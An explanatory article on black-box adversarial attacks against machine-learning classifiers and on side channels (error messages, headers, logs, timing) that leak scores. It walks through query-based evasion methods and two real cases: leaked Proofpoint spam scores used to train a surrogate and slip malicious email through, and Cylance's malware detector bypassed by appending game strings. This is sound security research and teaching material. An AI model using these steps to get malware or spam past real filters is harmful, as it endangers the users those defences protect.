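# Side-Channel Leakage from Machine Learning Systems and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks

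## What is a black-box attack, and what is a side channel in a machine learning system?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match a large collection of examples that people have labelled, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. Companies use classifiers to catch spam, malware and abusive pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing an input very slightly, sometimes by less than the eye can notice. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example.

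Finding an adversarial example is fairly easy for someone who has a copy of the model. An outsider who can only send inputs and look at the responses has to search for one, and researchers call that search a black-box attack. The length of the search depends on how much each response reveals. A deployed system often reveals more than its designers intended, for example through error messages or response times. Security engineers call such an unintended route a side channel.

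### An image moderation service, step by step

A photo-sharing site might check each uploaded picture and reply "accepted" or "rejected". A model first computes a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the picture is to break the rules. A later step compares the score with a threshold, say 0.5, and returns only the outcome, which researchers call a hard label. The pictures whose score equals the threshold make up the decision boundary. If we treat a picture with n pixel values as a point in n-dimensional space, the boundary is a surface that separates accepted pictures from rejected ones.

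The attacker has a picture x that the site rejects and wants a picture x′ = x + δ that the site accepts, with the change δ as small as possible. The usual measure of size is the Euclidean or L2 distance, the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ². *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) reports an average distance of 3.7 for an attack on ResNet, a common image classifier, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, that is a change of about 2.4 steps per value on the 0 to 255 scale. Some papers use other measures, such as the largest change to any single value, and their figures can't be converted into L2 distances without further information.

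An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The distinction matters only when there are more than two classes, so it doesn't apply to the moderation service, where the only alternative to "rejected" is "accepted".

Each upload together with its reply is one query. Attackers can't send unlimited queries, because services charge for them, limit their rate or close suspicious accounts. Sitawarin and his co-authors therefore give their attacker a limited query budget for each picture. But the total number of queries may be the wrong measure. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that most security systems exist to weed out bad inputs. A query flagged as bad is worse for the attacker than one that passes, because it triggers further checks. On the photo site,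 an account might be suspended after twenty rejected uploads but attract no attention after a thousand accepted ones.

So far the service has looked like a model with a threshold attached. In practice there is also a step before the model, because image models work on pictures of one fixed size and users upload pictures of every size. The whole service is then a chain of three functions:

g(f(t(x)))

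Here t is the preprocessor, which crops, resizes or compresses the upload; f is the model, which turns the processed picture into a score; and g is the downstream component, which turns the score into whatever the user sees. Sitawarin and colleagues use t and f in this way. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) describes a prediction service as a preprocessor, a neural network and a postprocessor applied in turn. Earlier, *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, treated the whole path from sensor to final action as the attack surface.

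Both outer steps discard information, which makes the attack harder. The preprocessor maps many different uploads to the same processed picture. Suppose t cuts the central 224-by-224 square out of a 256-by-256 image. The model then never receives 15,360 of the 65,536 pixels, nearly a quarter, so changes to them have no effect. An attacker who doesn't know about the crop perturbs the border as well. If the perturbation is spread evenly, this should make it longer by a factor of √(256²/224²), or about 14 per cent. Sitawarin and colleagues measured an excess of 8 to 16 per cent across the attacks they tried. The output step, g, returns the same "rejected" for a score of 0.99 and a score of 0.51, so the attacker cannot tell when a picture is almost at the boundary.

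The formula treats each upload on its own, but some systems, called stateful detectors, compare a new query with earlier ones and block users who send many similar inputs. Their replies depend on the query history as well as on x.

### What the attacker sees

Attacks differ mainly in how much of this chain the attacker can see. At one extreme, the white-box setting, the attacker sees everything: the weights, the architecture and the surrounding code. The attacker can then calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the picture lowers the score fastest, and follow it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls full access a very strong assumption and says that its main use is to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

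If a service hides its model but returns the score, an attacker can still estimate the gradient by slightly changing the input and measuring the effect on the score. NIST calls these score-based attacks. Many commercial services return only some of the scores, such as those for the top few classes. Juuti and colleagues count this as a separate, less privileged level of access.

The photo site shows its user a hard label without a score, and each reply carries at most one bit. Attacks that use only hard labels are called decision-based attacks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an early example, the Boundary Attack, which starts with a heavily altered picture that already gets the wrong answer and shrinks the alteration while keeping the answer wrong. The paper argued that the hard-label case was the one to worry about, because most real systems disclose neither their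 internals nor their scores.

Attacks need more queries when the service returns less information. Juuti et al. quote earlier measurements for targeted attacks on an image classifier, which took a median of roughly 10,000 queries when the service returned all its scores, 50,000 when it returned only the top one, and 2.7 million when it returned only labels. Methods have improved since. NIST puts recent black-box techniques at typically under 1,000 queries, but that figure is not tied to a particular task or perturbation size, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. A leak that reveals scores from a label-only service could still save an attacker many queries.

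Some systems give the attacker no direct reply. The photo site might answer every upload with the same "thank you" and quietly hide the offending ones. The attacker can then train or download a surrogate model to stand in for the site's model, use white-box methods to craft an adversarial example against the surrogate, and try it on the real service. The example often fools the service too, because models that learn similar tasks tend to have similar decision boundaries, but this is unreliable for targeted attacks. Surrogates can also help when the system does reply. Juuti and colleagues used them to reduce the number of queries needed for a targeted attack on Google's image recognition service from an estimated 20,000 to about 500.

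NIST uses "gray-box" for the broad range of attacks between white-box and black-box, in which the attacker knows some facts about the system, such as its architecture, but not others. Leakage turns a black-box attack into a gray-box one. For example, an attacker who started with only hard labels and has since worked out the crop size is no longer attacking a fully black box, even though the service has published nothing.

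It is less clear how many real attackers go to such lengths. NIST reports that researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using any optimisation method. Results from one detector are weak evidence about attackers in general, but they are a reason not to assume that laboratory query counts reflect real attacks.

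### The side channel in cryptography

The term "side channel" comes from cryptography. NIST's glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* collects three definitions from the institute's publications. Two refer to information leaking from a "physical cryptosystem" and one from a "deployed cryptosystem", and all three list timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as examples. "Deployed" is the more useful word here because some of the most damaging leaks are not physical. The classic example is the padding oracle, and an attack on a classifier can use extra feedback in much the same way.

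Many encryption systems work on blocks of fixed length, often 8 bytes. If a message does not fill its last block, the sender pads it. One missing byte is filled with the value 1, two missing bytes are each filled with the value 2, and so on. In CBC mode, the sender XORs each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. XOR, written ⊕, compares two values bit by bit, and XORing with the same value twice restores the original. To decrypt a block y, the receiver runs the cipher backwards to get a secret intermediate value a, then XORs a with the previous encrypted block. The receiver then checks the padding and usually reports an error if it is malformed.

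*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that the error report is enough to break the secrecy of the message. An attacker who has intercepted y but does not know the key makes up a block r, places it in front of y and sends the pair to the receiver. The receiver computes a ⊕ r and checks its padding.

1. The attacker tries different values for the last byte of r until the padding error disappears. At that point a ⊕ r most likely ends in 1, the commonest valid padding, so the last byte of a equals the last byte of r XOR 1. (A few extra queries rule out the rarer case of a longer valid padding.)
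2. Knowing this byte, the attacker sets the last byte of r so that a ⊕ r ends in 2, and tries values for the second-last byte until the error disappears again. Now the block ends in 2, 2, which gives the second-last byte of a.
3. The same step, with 3, then 4, and so on, recovers the remaining bytes. XORing a with the encrypted block that really preceded y yields the original text.

A byte has 256 possible values, so finding each one takes 128 attempts on average, and finding a block of 8 bytes takes 1,024. The single bit "padding good" or "padding bad" makes this possible by revealing partial success, so the attacker can search for each byte separately instead of searching all 256⁸ possible blocks, about 18 billion billion.

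A message can carry an authentication code that a forger cannot produce. This defence failed to stop the attack in version 1.0 of TLS, the protocol that protected web traffic, because the receiver checked the padding before the code. It rejected every forged message, but gave one error if the padding was wrong and another if only the code was wrong. The difference revealed the missing bit. TLS did offer some other protection, because a padding error ended the session and the attacker had to start again, much as a rejected upload may end an account. The variant for mobile phones sent padding errors only as warnings and let the session continue. In a third protocol, IPSEC, the receiver discarded the bad message without replying and recorded the error in a log. Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that the lack of a reply, or the activity of whoever audited the log, could still reveal the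 bit.

His attack also worked on a newer encryption mode that had a mathematical proof of security against a certain class of attacks, and it recovered part of the secret key. The proof was correct, but it only covered attackers who couldn't see padding errors.

### The side channel in a machine learning system

Tests of a classifier in isolation have a similar gap, because they measure f but not t, g or the error handler. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) says that a system has a side channel if an attacker who probes the components around the model can learn significantly more about the training data, or about other users' queries, than an equally capable attacker could learn from the model alone. These components are training data filters, preprocessors, output filters, and filters that reject suspicious queries. The paper also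 draws the comparison with error messages in encryption, and stresses that the attacker only needs to send inputs and read the results, without physical access or fine measurement.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses the term "side channel" more narrowly, for leakage from the physical implementation, such as memory access patterns, execution time, power use and electromagnetic signals. It contrasts this with attacks through the query interface, so a careless error message would not count as a side channel. The distinction matters little to someone trying to get a picture past a moderator, because a leaked score helps the search equally whether it comes from a probe on the chip or an error message.

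Debenedetti and colleagues' definition concerns privacy and must be adapted for attacks on the correctness of decisions, which the security literature calls integrity attacks. In these attacks, the attacker gains a shorter search or a smaller perturbation. The bare model is no longer a sensible baseline, because a preprocessor by itself makes the attack harder. When Sitawarin and colleagues put a step such as resizing or compression in front of a ResNet classifier, the distance reached by the same attack rose from 3.7 to 28.5. A fairer baseline is the same attacker facing the same system but using only its official replies, taken at face value. The side channel's contribution is the attacker's gain over that baseline.

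The things an attacker might look at fall into four kinds.

**Written traces** are texts the system produces besides its answer, such as error messages, log entries and message headers. If the photo site responds to one failed upload with "file could not be resized to 224 × 224", the user learns what t does.

**Patterns of answers** appear only when the attacker compares many replies, each harmless on its own. For example, if changes to the border of a picture never alter the decision, even when the picture is very close to the decision boundary, the service probably crops the border away. This kind stretches the ordinary meaning of "side channel", because the attacker reads only the intended output. It belongs here because the attacker learns the design of the preprocessor, which no single reply was meant to reveal.

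**Time and physical signals** come from the work of computing the answer. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a method that builds adversarial examples using only processing time, by exploiting its link to the number of active units in the network. It also notes that the running time of non-maximum suppression, which many object detectors use to merge overlapping boxes around the same object, varies with the data and so leaks part of the detector's internal state. Power consumption and electromagnetic emissions are signals of the same kind, but an attacker usually has to be near the hardware to measure them.

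**Refusals** are responses in which the system returns no judgment of the input. For example, "rejected" is the moderation model's output, while "we cannot process this upload" shows that another component blocked the upload first. What a refusal reveals depends on what that component checks. If it pools queries from many users, as in one experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues, a refusal can reveal what other people have sent.

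The kinds overlap. A single refusal may leave three traces: the refusal itself, an error message, and a response that comes sooner than a verdict would have.

A score can be either official output or a side channel, depending on what the operator intended to disclose. Suppose the photo site replies "rejected, 0.73" and its documentation explains the number. The score is then part of the official output, and an attacker who uses it is carrying out an ordinary score-based attack. If the site instead replies only "rejected" but sends the user an email notification with 0.73 in a technical header, the score is a side channel, even though it is just as useful to the attacker. Suppose the operator had removed the score from the reply to stop score-based attacks, and then tested the service against attackers who see only hard labels. The operator will get a reassuring result, but it does not apply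 to anyone who reads the header.

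## Why does a little extra feedback shorten the attacker's search?

A score helps an attacker more than a verdict does, and a small model shows by how much. Take a spam filter that describes each message by 100 numbers, called features, such as the number of links or capital letters. It computes a linear score

s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

and blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold τ. The attacker has a blocked message x and doesn't know the weights w or the constant b. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the attacker can set each feature to any value, which real messages would rarely allow.

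### A filter with 100 features

Suppose the filter returns exact scores. The attacker sends x, then 100 variants of it, each with one feature raised by 1. Raising feature i changes the score by exactly wᵢ, so 101 queries recover every weight. The smallest change that brings the message to the decision boundary is then

δ = −(s(x) − τ) w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. A slightly longer step in the same direction gets the message delivered. If the attacker doesn't know τ, a few more queries along this direction will find it.

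Now suppose the filter returns only "blocked" or "delivered". If the attacker changes feature i alone, the label flips when the change reaches dᵢ = (τ − s(x))/wᵢ. The attacker doesn't know the sign of wᵢ, so for each feature they try a large increase and, if that fails, a large decrease. This takes up to 200 queries. They then find the flip by bisection: they test the midpoint between a blocked value and a delivered one, keep the half that contains the flip, and repeat. Ten rounds narrow the interval to 1/1,024 of its width, so 100 features take 1,000 queries. The product dᵢwᵢ is the same for every feature, which means that the distances give the weights up to a common factor. That factor cancels out of the smallest change:

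δᵢ = (1/dᵢ) / (1/d₁² + 1/d₂² + … + 1/d₁₀₀²)

If neither probe of a feature flips the label, that feature's weight is small, and the attacker can ignore it or start again from a message nearer the boundary.

The attacker has used up to 1,200 queries instead of 101. A cleverer scheme would not save many queries at the same precision, because 100 weights at ten bits each make 1,000 bits and a yes-or-no reply carries at most one. An exact score carries many bits, so the attacker needs fewer replies.

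Label-only attacks on linear models go back to the mid-2000s, but *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* points out that the early methods don't apply to other kinds of model. In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of w and changes with the picture, so the attacker has to estimate it again after every step.

### Search with scores

Raising one value at a time would take 150,529 queries for a single gradient of a 224-by-224 colour picture. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once, in random directions. Their estimate is

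ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σ [s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where u₁ to uₙ are the random directions and σ is a small step. Each direction enters the sum in proportion to how much the score rises along it. The components that agree with the true gradient add up, and the others mostly cancel. An estimate costs 2n queries however large the picture is, though for a given n it gets rougher as the picture grows. The attacker shifts every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount according to the sign of the estimate, clips the result so that no value strays too far from the original, and starts again. The paper puts the saving over earlier gradient-estimation attacks at two to three orders of magnitude.

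Some ways to use a score need fewer queries but are cruder. The one-sided difference s(x + σu) − s(x) needs only one new query per direction, because all the directions share s(x). Random search doesn't estimate a gradient, and the attacker just makes a random change and keeps it if the score improves. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, tested six score-based methods on eleven image classifiers. They altered the internal representation of an image generator rather than the pixels directly. With at most 360 queries per picture, the classifiers were still right on an average of 21.3 per cent of pictures when the attack used one-sided differences, and on 79.6 per cent when it used a random search that altered one coordinate at a time. Both methods had access to the same scores, so the value of a leaked score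 depends heavily on how the attacker uses it.

### Search with labels

A small change to the input can flip the label only near the decision boundary, so a search that uses only labels has to find the boundary and stay close to it.

The Boundary Attack does this by trial and error, starting from a picture that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise. In each round, it takes a small random step sideways, keeping its distance from the original, and then a smaller step towards the original. If the model still misclassifies the new picture, the attack keeps it; otherwise it goes back and tries another direction. The boundary looks flat close up, so about half of the sideways steps should succeed. If far fewer do, the attack shortens them.

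*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* reports that its attack, using only labels, needed an average of 1.2 million predictions per picture on ResNet-50 before it converged. A leading white-box attack, by Carlini and Wagner, took 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations. The final perturbations were of similar size, so the label-only attack made up for the missing information with more predictions. Most of those predictions went to refinement, and the attack needed far fewer to make the changes too small to notice.

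The Boundary Attack throws away its failed steps, although a failure also shows where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures as well. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Bisect along the line between the current picture, which gets the wrong answer, and the original, until the picture sits almost on the boundary.
2. Send B slightly altered copies of that picture and estimate the direction in which the wrong answer becomes most secure.
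3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the picture still gets the wrong answer, and return to the bisection.

The estimate in the middle step is

ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + ηuᵢ) uᵢ

where η is the size of the alteration and φ is +1 if the altered copy gets the wrong answer and −1 if it doesn't. This is the score formula with the change in score cut down to its sign. The paper proves that the estimate points in the right direction on average as η shrinks, provided that x lies on the boundary. Since bisection never lands exactly there, the attack also subtracts the average of φ from each term, which reduces the error when most copies fall on one side.

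HopSkipJump did much better than the Boundary Attack with the same feedback. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the median L2 distance after 1,000 queries was 9.75 for HopSkipJump and 36.86 for the Boundary Attack. The distances were 2.30 and 31.95 after 5,000 queries, and 0.84 and 2.71 after 20,000. Any estimate of a leak's value has to allow for such progress, because a better label-based method shrinks the advantage of having a score.

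Suppose the attacker holds a message on the spam filter's boundary and tries 100 random directions. We can measure how well the resulting estimate matches w by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. Averaging over the labels gives a cosine of about 0.62, and averaging over one-sided score differences gives about 0.70. Following these estimates makes the perturbation about 60 and 42 per cent longer than the minimum, respectively. So if the attacker only averages, a label at the boundary is almost as useful as a score. With exact scores, the attacker could do better by solving for all the weights instead. The remaining disadvantage of labels is that probes away from the boundary are useless, so the attacker has to start from a message or picture that already gets the wrong answer, which may be far from the original, and must find the boundary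 again after every move.

The same calculation explains why attacks on images take thousands of queries. With 150,528 values instead of 100, and a boundary that is flat nearby, 100 labels give a cosine of only about 0.02. Each step is only slightly better than a random one, so the attacker needs many of them.

Probing at the boundary has another drawback on a service that punishes rejected uploads, since about half the copies land on the rejected side. Scores don't necessarily solve this problem, because a score-based search that starts from the rejected picture also produces rejected uploads until it reaches the boundary.

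### Between scores and labels

The rounded query counts that Juuti and colleagues quote come from Ilyas and colleagues, who tested three levels of feedback on Inception v3, a classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. The attacks were targeted and could change each pixel value by at most 5 per cent of its range.

| Feedback to the attacker | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
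| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the service returns only its top class, the attacker can't see the target class's score unless that class ranks first. The attack therefore starts from a picture of the target class. It alternates between blending in the original picture and changing the pixels to raise the target's score, always keeping the target class in the reply.

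Without any score, the attacker has to construct a substitute. The paper's method adds random noise to many copies of the current picture and counts how many still get the target label. The further the picture is inside the target class, the more of its noisy copies keep that label, so the proportion roughly tracks the score. Each substitute score takes one query per copy, and one gradient estimate needs many substitute scores.

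The last two rows of the table differ only in whether each reply includes the top score, and the median attack took 54 times as many queries without it. The score doesn't explain the whole difference, because the label-only method was an early one and was tested on 100 pictures, against 1,000 for the others. Targeted attacks among 1,000 classes are also much harder than getting one picture past a yes-or-no moderator. To illustrate the difference in money, the paper quotes the 2018 price of a commercial service that detected indecent pictures, which was at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack would have cost about $110 with the top score and about $6,500 without it.

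### More recent measurements

Chen, Cheng and colleagues also compared the two kinds of feedback on the same ResNet-50. Their score-based attack used one-sided differences, and their label-based attack used an adapted HopSkipJump. Both altered the representation inside the image generator. With 360 queries per picture, the classifier was right on 20.8 per cent of pictures under the score-based attack and 37.9 per cent under the label-based one. With 720 queries, the figures were 10.3 and 39.4 per cent. Even with 7,200 queries per picture, the classifier was right on 45.2 per cent under the label-based attack.

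The label-based attack did worse with more queries because it leaves its pictures on the boundary, where rounding to 8-bit colour values returns many of them to the correct class. The extra queries bring each picture closer to the original but don't make it any safer from rounding. An attacker could avoid some of these failures by stopping a little beyond the boundary, though the perturbation would be larger. The score-based attack also had a limit on its perturbation while the label-based one did not, and the comparison was a side issue in the paper. It is reasonable evidence that scores still help when queries are few, but a poor basis for estimating how much.

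Two papers on defences make broader claims. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) says that the strongest score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, compared with thousands for label-based attacks, but it states this as background and doesn't measure both on one model. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls score-based attacks generally stronger, citing the 2018 work by Ilyas and colleagues as support.

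*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) offers a wider comparison, with 16 score-based and 13 label-based attacks run on the same set of classifiers. In both groups, the number of queries needed depended strongly on how far the picture started from the boundary, and some pictures took a very large number of queries or could not be attacked by any method. Newer architectures were also harder to attack than ResNet-50. Query counts are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model and pictures were used. When the benchmark varied the query budget, it measured the size of the perturbation for label-based attacks and the success rate for score-based ones, which makes it hard to state a single figure for how many labels a score is worth.

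### What a leak can supply

A side-channel measurement can replace the score even if it is on a different scale. Suppose the attacker observes m = h(s), where h is an unknown increasing function of the score s. The gradient of m is h′(s) times the gradient of s, so the two point the same way wherever h′(s) is positive, and the attacker can substitute m for s in the score formula. Processing time can serve this purpose if it varies smoothly with the score. A coarse signal also helps. If it divides the scores into 16 levels, each observation carries up to four bits, and the minimum number of queries for the spam filter falls from about 1,000 to about 250. The email header on the photo site is more useful still, because one reading replaces a whole batch of noisy copies.

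Other leaks don't reveal the score of a particular input but narrow the space that the attacker has to search. If an error message lists the 20 features that the spam filter uses, the attacker needs 21 queries with scores, or up to 240 with labels. For random directions at a flat boundary, the number of queries needed to reach a given cosine grows roughly in proportion to the number of values. An attacker who learns that the photo site cuts off nearly a quarter of every picture can save nearly a quarter of the queries for each estimate, and also avoids wasting perturbation on the border. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright also conjectured that the size of the input matters. HopSkipJump converged faster on 28-by-28 pictures of handwritten digits than on larger pictures, and it had not converged after 25,000 queries on 224-by-224 photographs. They named the smoothness of the boundary as a second possible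 factor, and digits and photographs differ in other ways besides size.

The most valuable leak may be one that identifies the model. If a log entry names a public model and the service uses it unaltered, the attacker can download the weights, prepare the attack offline and use one query to check it. An attacker who knows less can still take gradients from a surrogate model. Juuti and colleagues estimated gradients from a group of public models without querying the target, and compared this with a purely query-based attack that used 100 queries for each estimate. In *BlackboxBench*, too, the best attack in each group combined the target's replies with gradients from a surrogate.

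How much the attacker gains depends on how precisely the attacker identifies the target model. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred noticeably between models of the same family, such as a smaller and a larger ResNet. Between families, a shared type of architecture did not reliably predict transfer. Attacks that never query the target vary widely in their success. Under eight such attacks tested by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, the classifiers still labelled between 17.7 and 58.4 per cent of pictures correctly, averaged over the targets and, for most attacks, over the surrogates. An attacker also gains by combining different kinds of leak, since a surrogate can suggest directions and a leaked score can show which of them work on the real system.

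### When a leak doesn't help

A signal can't guide a search if it stays constant while the score changes, and sometimes the score itself barely changes. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network so that its scores in use are almost 0 or 1. The decision boundary remains, but the scores are so flat around most pictures that small changes have no visible effect on them. In the tests in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a simple gradient attack failed completely against two such networks. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use scores, still succeeded. Its perturbations were not much larger than on the undefended network for handwritten digits and about one and a half times as long for small colour photographs. (The paper reports squared distances, which make the second gap look larger.) Leaked scores from those networks would therefore have been of little use in a search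 by small changes to an attacker who already saw the labels.

Noise can make a signal useless in practice. When the attacker makes a smaller change to the input, the difference between the two readings shrinks but the noise doesn't. Larger changes give a clearer reading, but eventually they reach a region where the gradient is different. The attacker can also repeat each measurement and average the results, but each repetition takes another query. On the spam filter, an attacker who has to measure each score twelve times sends 1,212 queries, more than the label-based search needs. Using a noisy score can therefore be worse than having no score.

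Finally, a signal may depend on the score and still be redundant. Suppose the photo site takes 40 milliseconds to accept a picture and 60 to reject one, and the time doesn't otherwise vary with the score. An attacker who can read the site's decision in its reply learns nothing more from the timing. But if the site answers every upload with the same "thank you", the 20-millisecond difference reveals the label that the operator meant to hide, and the attacker can start HopSkipJump.

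## What do error messages, logs and message headers give away?

Error messages, logs and message headers take less skill to use than other leaks, because the attacker only has to read them. They help administrators find out why the system held back a message and developers find out why an upload failed, but they become a leak when outsiders can read them too. In 2019, two groups of security researchers used such text against two commercial products, a spam filter and a malware detector.

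### Spam scores in returned mail

Proofpoint sells software that screens a company's incoming email. Its Email Protection product wrote spam scores into a header, one of the technical lines at the top of a message that mail programs normally hide. Customers used the header to see the scores in other mail software further down the line. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) traces the leak to bounce messages, which came about as follows:

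1. An outsider sends a message to an address that doesn't exist at the company.
2. Proofpoint's software scores the message, adds the header and passes the message on to the company's own mail server.
3. The mail server finds no such mailbox and returns the message to the sender, with the header still attached.

The leak therefore came from a downstream component that Proofpoint hadn't made. No employee saw the probe because the mailbox didn't exist. If the filter blocked bad messages outright, only a message that had passed it could bounce, so a bounce gave the sender a hard label even without the header, which added a score.

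Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security presented an attack based on these scores at a security conference in September 2019. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), the short note that accompanies their code, describes the attack as stealing sets of scored emails and training a copy of the model on them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case, and PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reproduces steps from the catalogue's record. From several available scores, the researchers used simple correlation to choose the one that best reflected the product's overall assessment of an email. This was "mlxlogscore", which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages. They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in a message, ignoring word order.

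The network served as a surrogate model that they could query offline as often as they liked. They learned from it that words such as "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were associated with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with bad ones. They used this to write malicious emails that received good scores from the real product.

A surrogate can also learn from hard labels, but more slowly. Two messages that pass the filter get the same label, though their scores may show that one only just passed.

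*CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), appeared on 30 March 2020 and covers versions of Proofpoint's Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. Proofpoint replied that all versions were affected but rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. That rating includes a small loss of confidentiality, from the disclosure of the scores, and no loss of integrity. It leaves out the malicious emails that the scores help an attacker deliver, although NVD's description gives delivering them as the attacker's goal.

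Proofpoint also argued that the attack would rarely work in practice. It said that mlxlogscore was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block spam, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because an interim score can guide a search as long as it rises and falls with the final one, and the researchers had picked this score for its relationship with the others. The other two points are plausible, but Proofpoint gave no test results to support them. Neither NVD nor MITRE's summary gives a success rate, so it is hard to say how well the attack would have worked against a typical customer.

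Proofpoint's response listed two configuration changes and no software patch. Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on recipient verification, which stops mail for non-existent addresses before it reaches the second server. Customers could also stop adding the header, which Proofpoint said would not affect the product's core functions. Recipient verification is the stronger measure because it prevents the bounce. Removing the header hides the score, but the sender can still learn from a bounce that the message got through.

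The case is in the past, but the public record doesn't show how many customers changed their settings. In a model card from June 2026, Proofpoint (2026) describes repeated retraining of its detection models and withholds its training methods. The card doesn't mention the header or the old engine. Microsoft 365 still writes scan results into the headers of all incoming mail, according to Microsoft's *Anti-spam message headers in cloud organizations*. *Examine message headers and spam confidence levels* describes a header value that rates how likely the message is to be spam. This kind of value becomes a side channel if a bounce message returns it to the sender.

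### A malware detector's log

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Skylight Cyber, a small Australian security company, bypassed it. The researchers installed the software on their own machine and turned on verbose logging, which made it record its work in more detail, including a score for each file. Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852 after they changed one byte of it. They tried other files and worked out that the scale ran from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless.

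The log showed them a score instead of a verdict, but not how the product calculated it, so they took the installed program apart. Cylance had encrypted the model but shipped the key with it. They didn't need the key to score files, because they found the product's own scoring function and wrote a small program that called it. The function returned −0.852764 for the altered Mimikatz, which matched the log and confirmed that they had the right function. They could then score any file without the log.

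The product described each file by 7,000 features, many of which depended on the strings, or pieces of text, inside the file. It also had a second mechanism that could override the model for a few families of programs, one of which was an online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the model to accept the game, which might have biased it towards the game's strings. They bought the game and added its strings to the end of the altered Mimikatz, and the score rose from −852 to +999.

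They later cut the added text from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes by keeping only the strings that the model used. When they appended this text several times to each of 384 malicious files, the product marked 88.54 per cent of the files as harmless. Adding 60 kilobytes is a larger change than faintly altering a photograph, but text at the end of a program doesn't normally affect how it runs, and a malware author cares more about that than about the size of the change.

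Skylight Cyber's researchers used the log as a starting point and a check on their work when they bypassed Cylance's malware detector, but a patient analyst could probably have managed without it. According to their first-hand account, they learned the model's inner workings by reverse engineering. They considered imitating a program on the override list but gave up because they would have had to match thousands of features, so they used the list only to choose which strings to try. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, which reproduces steps from MITRE's record, instead says that verbose logging exposed the model's inner workings, and it attributes the bypass to the override mechanism.

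Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019, and Cylance deployed a patch automatically three days later. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) quotes the company as saying that it had added checks for manipulated features, strengthened the model against features that carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. None of these changes concerned the log. Cylance reported that the bypass had worked on 50 per cent of files in its own tests, while the centre gives the reported figure as roughly 85 per cent.

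Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, thought that the patch would block the published strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but that the remaining features almost certainly still left enough room for tampering. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they couldn't check. These records don't cover any version after 2019, so they don't show whether later ones had the same weakness. MITRE classes this case and the Proofpoint one as exercises, meaning that they were carried out by researchers rather than criminals.

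### What an error message can contain

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an attacker's access to a system and the attacker's knowledge of it. The Proofpoint header improved access by giving scores to people who should have had at most hard labels. Error messages can also improve access, but more often they add to the attacker's knowledge, and some facts help an attacker much more than others.

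Error messages often state the sizes and formats that a service accepts. "Images must be at least 224 pixels wide" hints at the size of picture that the model works on. Suppose the photo site shrinks every upload to 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who perturbs a 1,024 by 1,024 picture has 3.1 million values to search over. Uploading it at 224 by 224 instead cuts that number by a factor of about 21, and the queries needed for each gradient estimate fall roughly in proportion. The attacker could get part of this reduction without the message by guessing 224, which is a common size. The list of accepted formats matters less, but it shows whether the attacker can use a format such as PNG, which preserves small changes exactly, or only JPEG, which may blur them.

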